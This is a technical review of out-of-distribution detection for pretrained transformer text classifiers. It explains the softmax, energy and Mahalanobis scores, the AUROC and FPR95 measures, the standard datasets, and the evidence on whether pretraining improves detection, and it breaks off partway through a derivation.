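# Out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers built on pretrained transformers

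## The detection task, the kinds of shift and the measures of success

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed list of classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the subjects of news stories or the requests a chatbot can handle. Eventually, people send it texts that fit none of these classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report that work on text now usually starts with a pretrained transformer such as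 BERT.

A bank's chatbot might support 15 kinds of request, called intents, such as checking a balance, paying a bill and moving money between accounts. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", no intent fits, but the classifier assigns one anyway, and the customer may get an account balance in reply. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the same failure with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one. Their dataset, CLINC150, includes the sports question as an example of an out-of-scope request, which is a message to a dialogue system that matches none of its supported intents. They argue that such messages are inevitable because few users know exactly what a system can do. They also weigh the two possible errors differently, since a customer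 can rephrase a valid request that triggers a fallback reply, but one whose unsupported request is accepted gets an answer to some other question.

### How a classifier turns a text into a class

A transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the network updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors, computing the weights from the vectors themselves. The word "checking" therefore has different final vectors in "move money to my checking" and "checking the weather". An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, computes each token's vector using the whole text, while a decoder-only large language model (LLM), such as LLaMA, uses only that token and the ones before it.

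Pretraining gives the network its general knowledge of language. Developers pretrain an encoder by hiding some of the words in a very large body of unlabelled text and adjusting the network's weights until it predicts the missing words well. They pretrain a decoder-only LLM to predict the next token. BERT's pretraining text contained roughly 3 billion tokens, according to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

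After pretraining, the network can produce an embedding for any text, which is a single vector, taken from one of the layers, that represents the whole text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used the vector of a special token placed at the start of the text. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens instead made almost no difference to their detection results.

To build a classifier, developers add a classification layer, which converts the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. They then fine-tune the model, which means training the new layer, and usually all the layers beneath it, on labelled examples. If they leave the pretrained weights unchanged, the model is called frozen.

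The last step is the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities. If $f_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$ for text $x$, and there are $K$ classes, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1 for any text. With 15 intents, the largest is therefore at least 1/15. The chatbot always acts on the most probable intent because the formula has no option for "none of these".

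Developers can add a sixteenth class for everything else, as Larson and colleagues did. But the extra class needs training examples, and no sample of unsupported requests covers everything people might type. Lang and colleagues warn that a small sample can bias the detector towards the kinds of OOD text it contains.

Classifiers often spread probability unevenly over the classes even when a text is unfamiliar, because the exponential function in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

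### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source and classes as the labelled data used to train the classifier. OOD text differs from that data in its classes, domain or style. Uppaal and colleagues make clear that the definition does not depend on the pretraining corpus. For example, RoBERTa's pretraining text almost certainly included plenty about sport, but a question about sport is still OOD for the bank's classifier.

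Texts can differ from the labelled data in more than one way. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which are informative about the label, and background features, which are not. In a film review, words of praise are semantic features and the film's genre is a background feature.

Under semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was absent from the classifier's training data. "How are my sports teams doing" is an example for the banking chatbot. Under background shift, the classes stay the same but the domain, style or length changes. For example, a classifier trained to separate positive from negative film reviews might receive "A beautifully written novel, the best I have read this year". The correct label is still "positive", but the review is about a book. Real texts often shift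 in both ways at once, and Arora and colleagues label each case by whichever shift dominates.

OOD text is also classified by its distance from the ID text. Near-OOD text comes from the same domain as the ID text, while far-OOD text comes from a different domain or dataset. For a banking chatbot with no mortgage intent, "can I get a mortgage with a five percent deposit" is near-OOD and "two dogs are running along a beach" is far-OOD. Near-OOD text should be harder to detect, and an early result points that way. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tested how well its confidence separated newspaper text from other text, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The score was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

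Researchers disagree about whether a system should reject background-shifted text. Lang and colleagues focus their survey on semantic shift and treat robustness to new domains and styles as a separate but related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a model should classify unfamiliar text correctly where it can, and detect text that belongs to no known class.

High detection scores under background shift mean little unless one knows whether the classifier was failing on the shifted texts. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on short film reviews, and it got 93.8% of such reviews right. It also got 92.0% right on long film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses, so rejecting those texts would mostly have thrown away correct answers. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from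 a different source.

OOD detection is also distinct from detecting misclassified ID text. If the chatbot mistakes "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" for a balance enquiry, it has misclassified a request it supports. The request isn't OOD, and the remedy is a better classifier or a clarifying question. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between detecting errors on inputs from the training distribution and detecting inputs from outside it.

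The same score can work well for detecting a classifier's errors and less well for detecting out-of-distribution text, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's top probability for both tasks. With film reviews, it reached 82% on the scale above for detecting the classifier's errors and 95% for detecting product reviews from another dataset. With newsgroup posts, it reached 89% for errors and 75% for posts on five subjects left out of training.

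### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. With scores arranged so that a higher value means a less familiar text, the rule in Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, is to reject text $x$ if $s(x) \geq \theta$ and to accept it otherwise. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that ID text scores high.)

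The usual way to set $\theta$ is to score a set of ID texts and choose the value below which 95% of the scores fall. This requires no OOD examples. Larson and colleagues instead chose the threshold that worked best on validation data containing out-of-scope requests, which developers can do only if they have collected such requests.

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's probability for its top class. A low value signals OOD text, so the score is

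$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top probability as a baseline score but warned that it is misleading as a measure of confidence. A top probability of 91% doesn't mean a 91% chance of being right. For detection, it is enough that OOD texts tend to have lower top probabilities than ID texts, even if both are high.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced MSP with a quantity they call the energy:

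$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, which marks the text as familiar, and a higher energy signals OOD text. At $T = 1$ the two scores are linked by

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = E(x) + \max_y f_y(x).$$

The logarithm of MSP equals the energy computed after subtracting the largest logit from all the logits, which discards their overall level. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one text the logits 2, 1 and 0 and another the logits 12, 11 and 10. The top probability is 0.67 for both, but the energies are about −2.4 and −12.4, so an energy threshold can separate two texts that have the same MSP. Liu and colleagues show a real case with images, in which an ID and an OOD picture had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

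Whether the overall level of the logits carries useful information is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of ID data, but the standard training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't directly fix their overall level. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive larger logits than others on ID data regardless of the input, so raw energy mixes this class bias with evidence about the particular text. It proposes subtracting each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

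MSP and energy both depend on the classification layer. Other scores use the embedding directly. One of these is the Mahalanobis score, the squared distance from the embedding to the nearest class mean, rescaled by the covariance of the ID embeddings.

### Measures of success

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD text caught against the share of ID text wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher OOD score than a random ID text, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

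Suppose four ID texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD texts score 3.5 and 5. There are eight ways to pair an OOD text with an ID text. The OOD text at 5 scores higher than all four ID texts, and the one at 3.5 scores higher than three of them. The OOD text therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%.

A deployed system needs a single threshold, and two further measures describe its errors at that threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD text accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID text. With only four ID texts, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must lie above 4. The OOD text at 3.5 is then accepted too, and FPR95 is 1/2. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of ID text flagged when the threshold flags 95% of OOD text. Flagging both OOD texts requires lowering the threshold to 3.5, which also flags the ID text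 at 4, so the false alarm rate is 1/4.

Papers use these names in opposite senses. The meaning of "FPR" (false positive rate) depends on which kind of text counts as positive. Liu, Uppaal, Lang and their colleagues count ID text as positive, so a false positive is an OOD text that the system accepted. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, count OOD text as positive, so their "FPR" at 95% is a false alarm rate. Their written definition describes a third quantity, the share of flagged texts that are ID, which would be 1/3 in the example above. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Arora and colleagues, call the false alarm rate FAR95.

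The two measures can give very different values for the same detector. Podolskiy and colleagues report both, and for an older recurrent network scored with MSP on CLINC150 they found a false alarm rate of 31.2% and an FPR95 of 50.7%. A reader who saw these numbers in separate papers, both called FPR95, might well conclude that one detector was much better than the other.

A new method can also improve one measure much more than another. Across six OOD image datasets, Liu and colleagues cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% by switching from MSP to energy, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. MSP already ranked most pairs of in-distribution and OOD images correctly, and the gain came near the threshold.

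For text, Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of energy depends on the data and the training time. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts and used sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia as OOD text. Energy raised AUROC from 75.7% to 84.9% after one pass through the training data, but only from 83.3% to 85.3% after ten. With long film reviews as ID text and short ones as OOD text, energy was slightly worse than MSP after one pass and slightly better after ten.

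None of the three measures depends on how common OOD text is. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does change with the share of OOD text in the test set.

### The datasets

According to Lang and colleagues, researchers get OOD test text by having people write it, holding out some classes of an existing dataset, or taking text from a different dataset.

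CLINC150 belongs to the first group. Larson and colleagues had crowd workers write 22,500 queries for 150 intents, along with 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Some out-of-scope queries were failed attempts at a supported intent, and workers wrote others in response to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. The intents fall into 10 domains of 15 each. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) includes tests on single domains, such as banking, with the same out-of-scope queries. The standard test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) still uses it. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026), which detects out-of-scope requests with a small encoder, re-splits the data 6:1:3, so its results aren't directly comparable with those on the original split.

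The OOD sentences in ROSTD were also written by hand. Gangal and colleagues added about 4,590 of them to an existing collection of about 43,000 requests to a digital assistant. The writers saw examples of every supported intent and had to write sensible English that fitted none of them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Two people who had not written the sentences then checked each one.

Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) released SNIPS in *Snips Voice Platform*. It has roughly 14,500 requests in only seven intents, such as asking for the weather or rating a book. It contains no OOD text, so researchers hold out some intents as OOD, typically keeping enough to cover about 75% of the data, and average their results over several random choices of intents.

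20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups on 20 subjects, including computer hardware, motorcycles and space. Researchers often use it as the ID text and take the OOD text from other datasets.

SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative. SST-2 has short reviews by professional critics, while IMDB has 50,000 full-length reviews by amateurs. Using one as ID text and the other as OOD text creates a background shift.

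*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) describes NewsCategory, a collection of about 210,000 HuffPost headlines with short summaries, sorted into 42 categories. Researchers train on some categories and treat the others as OOD. The shift is then semantic and within a single domain, so the OOD text is near-OOD. Some categories overlap heavily, so Uppaal and colleagues kept pairs such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split.

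## Comparisons of pretrained transformers with models trained from scratch

One way to test whether pretraining helps is to train several classifiers on the same labelled data and compare how well their scores separate the same OOD text from ID text. This shows which classifier detects OOD text best, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining is the reason, because a pretrained transformer usually also differs from an older classifier in architecture and size.

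### Eleven sentiment classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained eleven classifiers on the short film reviews of SST-2 and used MSP as the OOD score. They took OOD text, none of it used in training, from five other datasets: 20 Newsgroups posts, Multi30K photo captions, English sentences from the translation dataset WMT16, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, which are used to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

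Seven of the classifiers were older designs. The bag-of-words model uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The other six use word2vec or GloVe, two published sets of word vectors learned from large amounts of text, with one fixed vector per word. Hendrycks and colleagues combined each set with three networks. One averages the vectors, one is an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the words in order and keeps a running summary), and one is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words.

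The other four were fine-tuned transformers: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Mean false alarm rate at 95% detection (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 81.4 | 86.2 | 51.8 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 80.3 | 76.9 | 64.5 |
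| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | – | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 43.0 | 88.7 |

All four transformers did better than all seven older classifiers on both averages, but they were still far from reliable. To catch 95% of the OOD text, even BERT-large would wrongly flag almost a third of the film reviews. The test was also fairly easy, since none of the five OOD datasets consists of film reviews, which makes all of the OOD text far-OOD.

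RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC but a worse false alarm rate than DistilBERT because of two datasets. Its false alarm rate was 22% for newsgroup posts but 61% for photo captions and 65% for the WMT16 sentences. Averaging GloVe vectors did better on captions, at 52%. Yet RoBERTa's AUROC for captions was 89%, so it was less confident about most captions than about most reviews. These two results could both occur if a small share of captions received very high confidence. Detecting 95% of captions would then require a confidence threshold so high that 61% of reviews fall below it and are wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution.

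### How a detector can do worse than chance

Random scores would give an AUROC of 50% and a false alarm rate of 95%, because flagging 95% of OOD text would also flag 95% of reviews. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 17% and a false alarm rate of 100%. Given a random post and a random review, it was usually more confident about the post, even though it was trained only on film reviews.

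With two classes, the top probability depends only on the gap $d$ between the two logits:

$$\max_y p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|d|}}.$$

In the simplest bag-of-words classifier, each word adds a positive or negative weight to $d$. A ten-word review with one strongly positive word might reach $d = 1.5$, which gives a top probability of 0.82. A 200-word post might contain no opinion, but the small accidental weights of its many words could add up to $d = 4$, which gives a top probability of 0.98. MSP would then rank the post as more familiar than the review.

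Hendrycks and colleagues did not test whether length was the cause, but their other results are compatible with it. The same model's AUROC was 77% on photo captions, which are short. Reversing the score would therefore not be a reliable fix, because it would raise the AUROC for newsgroup posts from 17% to 83% but lower it for captions from 77% to 23%, and nobody knows in advance which kind of text will arrive.

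A detector can also be better than chance on one measure and worse than chance on the other. For the RTE sentence pairs, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 63% and a false alarm rate of 100%. It was less confident about most of the pairs than about most reviews, but more confident about a few of them than about almost any review.

### Accuracy on shifted text

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls under background shift. When they trained on the short reviews of SST-2 and tested on the long reviews of IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.8%, and the word2vec LSTM's fell from 87.5% to 78.0%. When they trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.0%, and the LSTM's fell from 89.9% to 63.7%.

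The difference was even larger for rating how similar two sentences are. When the models were trained on photo captions and tested on video captions, the correlation between the LSTM's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's correlation stayed at 0.94.

However, the transformers sometimes lost more. When the test moved from short reviews to long ones, the convolutional network with GloVe lost 3.8 points, while BERT-base lost 4.4 and BERT-large lost 5.3, although the convolutional network started from a lower level. Bigger versions of BERT also did not lose less than smaller ones.

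### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that good detection simply comes with accuracy, and the results in the table above support them. The LSTM with word2vec was the most accurate of the older classifiers but the worst of all eleven at detection. Averaged GloVe vectors gave the lowest accuracy but better detection than either LSTM. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier but raised more false alarms than either version of BERT.

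*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that, across 54 image classifiers, higher accuracy generally goes with better detection by maximum softmax probability. Among classifiers with about 75% accuracy or more, though, detection varies more widely and the pretraining data matters more. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that pretraining improved OOD detection in image classifiers even where it barely changed their accuracy.

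The amount of pretraining text does not by itself explain why pretrained transformers are better detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's developers used roughly 840 billion tokens, about 280 times as many as BERT's, yet classifiers built on GloVe are much worse detectors. But GloVe stores a single vector per word, so it cannot represent the different meanings of "checking" in different sentences, however much text it is trained on. The comparison therefore leaves open whether more text helps a network that can make use of it.

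Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the diversity of the pretraining text matters. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) lists BERT's pretraining text at 13 gigabytes and RoBERTa's, which is also more varied, at 160. The additional text may explain why RoBERTa kept more of its accuracy on long reviews than BERT-large did. But RoBERTa had a higher false alarm rate, 43.0% compared with 30.5% for BERT-large, and its AUROC was nearly the same. RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

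*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) varied the pretraining data for image models. The quantity of data was the main influence on how well accuracy held up under distribution shift. Cutting the number of classes to a quarter while quadrupling the images per class made no difference. These results cover only accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about out-of-distribution detection.

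The benefit may come more from the pretraining task, such as predicting hidden words, than from the pretraining text. Such tasks are called self-supervised because the text itself supplies the right answers. Krishna and colleagues tested this idea for accuracy. For each of ten datasets, they fine-tuned three versions of ELECTRA, a small transformer that learns to spot which words in a text another network has replaced. One version started from random weights, one had standard pretraining on books and Wikipedia, and one was pretrained only on that dataset's own texts, without their labels.

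Pretraining on a dataset's own texts outperformed standard pretraining on seven of the ten datasets. On news stories, accuracy was 91.8% when training started from random weights, 94.3% after pretraining on the stories themselves, and 93.7% after standard pretraining. On MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding figures were 65.5%, 78.4% and 82.3%, so pretraining on a broader range of texts did help there. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa's architecture, pretraining on the dataset's own texts did better on five of the ten datasets.

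Most of the gain in accuracy can therefore come without a large outside corpus. Whether the same holds for OOD detection is unknown. It may not, because a model trained only on film reviews has never had to represent a post about motorcycles and may not be able to do so suitably. Models with similar accuracy can also behave differently. When two classifiers were built with the two kinds of pretraining, one was right and the other wrong on 14.8% of MNLI examples, compared with 6% to 7% for two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. Measuring OOD detection on these models would help to separate the two explanations.

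*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) explains the gain in accuracy more specifically. Training data often contains misleading patterns. For instance, sentences that share many words may usually, but not always, agree in meaning. According to the paper, pretraining helps a model learn more from the few training examples that break such a pattern. This explains why a classifier might stay accurate under shift, but not why its confidence should fall on text that has no correct label.

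### Separating pretraining from architecture

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models that differ in architecture, number of parameters and pretraining all at once. Six of the seven older classifiers also began with word vectors pretrained on billions of words of text, and only the bag-of-words model was trained entirely on the film reviews. The study therefore mostly compares pretrained word vectors with pretrained whole networks.

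In the table, replacing word2vec with GloVe raised mean AUROC by 12.7 points for averaged vectors, 11.1 for the LSTM and 3.0 for the convolutional network. Replacing the LSTM with the convolutional network raised it by 20.2 points with word2vec and 12.1 with GloVe. BERT-base scored 15.6 points higher than the best older classifier, so a change of architecture alone can produce a difference as large as the one usually credited to pretraining. Model size seems to matter less, at least within one family, since BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 0.3 points higher.

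A direct test would be to train the same transformer once from pretrained weights and once from random weights, then compare OOD detection. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) made a similar comparison between LSTMs trained from scratch and fine-tuned BERT models in three languages, but its datasets were too small to train a transformer from scratch.

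The BERT models detected OOD text better than the LSTMs in Danish, but not in Finnish. In Danish, where the task was to find names in news text and the OOD texts were tweets, the BERT models all reached an AUROC of 86% and the LSTMs between 50% and 65%. One of those BERT models labelled only 22% of words correctly on average, which is further evidence that detection doesn't depend on accuracy. In Finnish, where the task was to label parts of speech, a group of LSTMs voting together reached an AUROC of 67% and the best BERT model reached 64%.

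On the English intents of CLINC150, the group of LSTMs reached 92%. The best BERT model and a single LSTM both reached 88%.

None of these figures is very reliable. The Danish OOD set contains only 109 tweets. On CLINC150, the two BERT models classified just 45% and 79% of requests correctly. Ulmer and colleagues left out other English models that failed to train properly, and they report the best of several scores for each model. The results still show that a pretrained transformer isn't guaranteed to outperform models trained from scratch, particularly several LSTMs combined.

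More recent work has mostly compared one pretrained model with another. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared frozen BERT with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of decoder-only LLMs. It scored each text by the Mahalanobis distance of its embedding from a single mean of all the ID embeddings. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 79.1% with BERT to 85.6% with the smallest Qwen3 model and 90.3% with the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. With film reviews as ID text, BERT reached 96.5%, higher than all three Qwen3 models. The gains within the Qwen3 family suggest that scale helps on intent data, but the study included no model without pretraining.

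Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, held the architecture fixed by training two transformers, RoBERTa and T5, from both pretrained and random weights. They measured how confident the models were when right and when wrong, but not OOD detection. Pretraining consistently raised confidence in wrong answers.

### Overconfidence and ranking

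The finding by Chen and colleagues seems hard to reconcile with better detection by MSP. Other studies of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, make the results even harder to explain. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on ID text, and that their calibration error on text from other domains was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models.

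Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, found nearly the reverse. They trained BERT and a convolutional network on 15 of the subjects in 20 Newsgroups. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its calibration error on in-distribution text was higher (9.5% against 4.0%). It was also overconfident about posts on the five subjects left out of training.

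Chen and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of task. On a hard task, pretraining raises both accuracy and confidence, so the two stay close. Once accuracy levels off, further fitting raises only confidence.

An overconfident model can still detect OOD text if its MSP is lower for OOD text than for ID text. Kong and colleagues object to AUROC because a model can score well on it while remaining confident about OOD text, so their own measure rewards low confidence in absolute terms. With a fine-tuned transformer, a round-number threshold such as 0.5 may catch almost no OOD text. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold from ID scores.

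### Training on wrong labels

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) used SST-2 and IMDB to test ten of the model types that Hendrycks and colleagues had studied. They measured accuracy after training on wrong labels and did not test OOD detection, so the paper is not the direct counter-evidence it appears to be.

The researchers flipped 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. In their summary by model type, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 80.4% for transformers and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs. This contradicts their statement that transformers were more accurate at every noise level. However, in a second table, which lists each model's maximum accuracy, RoBERTa (88.7%) and BERT-large (88.0%) are ahead of both LSTMs at the same noise level. The accuracy ranking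 under noise is therefore unclear.

The main conclusion rests on a different measure, the change in the share of flipped labels divided by the resulting change in accuracy. A model whose accuracy barely changes gets a very high value, even if that accuracy is low. In the second table, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the accuracy of averaged word2vec vectors from 80.8% to 80.5%, a ratio of about 130. BERT-base fell from 91.4% to 80.4%, a ratio of about 2.7, and ended up almost as accurate as word2vec. The measure therefore depends on how far a model's accuracy can fall as well as on how well the model resists noise.

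Image classifiers show the opposite result. When Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replaced labels at random, pretraining cut an image classifier's average error across noise levels from 28.7% to 15.9% on a ten-class dataset. The pretrained networks needed 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for those trained from scratch. Longer training on wrong labels makes a network memorise them, so some of the protection may come from being able to stop early.

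## What the Mahalanobis distance measures and what it assumes

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a text's embedding lies from the embeddings of the training data, scaled by how much those embeddings vary. MSP depends only on how a classifier divides probability among its classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed the distance as a detection score for neural classifiers and tested it on images. Podolskiy et al. later applied the same formulas to text.

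### From a Gaussian model to a distance

Lee and colleagues assume that the embeddings of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Each class $y$ has its own mean $\mu_y$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If a text has the embedding $z$, with $D$ dimensions, its probability density under class $y$ is

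$$p(z \mid y) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_y^2(z)\right), \qquad d_y^2(z) = (z-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_y).$$

Here $d_y^2(z)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the text to the class mean. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(z \mid y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_y^2(z) - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|.$$

The last two terms are the same for every text and, because the classes share $\Sigma$, for every class. A low density therefore always means a large distance, and the detection score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

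$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_y d_y^2(z).$$

Developers estimate each mean by averaging the training embeddings of that class. For the covariance, they subtract from each of the $N$ training embeddings the mean of its own class, then pool the results:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \hat\mu_{y_i})(z_i - \hat\mu_{y_i})^\top.$$

This requires labelled ID text, but no OOD examples and no further training of the network.

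### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, a class has its mean at the origin, and the variances are 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. The squared distance is then

$$d^2(z) = \frac{z_1^2}{4} + \frac{z_2^2}{0.25}.$$

The point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9. The standard deviations along the two axes are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 3, even though the first is twice as far away in Euclidean distance. If the class were Gaussian, about 32% of its own texts would score above 2.25 and only about 1% above 9. When the dimensions are correlated, the inverse covariance does the same rescaling along tilted axes.

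If we add a second, equally common class with its mean at (−4, 0) and the same covariance, a text at the origin has squared Mahalanobis distances of 0 and 4 from the two means, so the first class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. At (0, 1.5) the squared distances are 9 and 13. The difference is still 4, so the probability is still 0.88, and MSP can't separate this text from the one at the origin, even though it lies three standard deviations from the nearer class mean.

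### The link with softmax classifiers

The example follows from a general result that Lee and colleagues used to justify their model. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of texts that belong to class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ is proportional to $\pi_y e^{-d_y^2(z)/2}$. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$d_y^2(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_y.$$

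The first term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is a softmax over the logits

$$f_y(x) = \mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_y + \log\pi_y,$$

which are linear in $z$, just like the output of an ordinary classification layer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian with a shared covariance. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance do lead to a softmax classifier, but so do many other distributions, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian embeddings. As evidence, they report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This suggests the classes are well separated, but gives little information about their shape.

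The derivation is more useful for explaining what the distance adds. The cancelled term, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, is missing from the logits, so neither MSP nor energy can recover it. In the example above, MSP and energy stay constant as a text's embedding moves straight up from the origin, while the Mahalanobis score keeps rising.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD data. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score raised AUROC from 89.9% to 93.9% and lowered FPR95 from 67.5% to 45.5%. To reach their best AUROC, 99.1%, they also combined scores from several layers and slightly altered the pixels of each image before scoring it. Altering pixels has no direct counterpart for text, which consists of discrete tokens.

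### Why directions of low variance matter

The distance has another form that shows where its signal comes from. Any covariance matrix has $D$ perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID embeddings along direction $i$, and $a_i$ is the coordinate of $z - \mu_y$ along it, then

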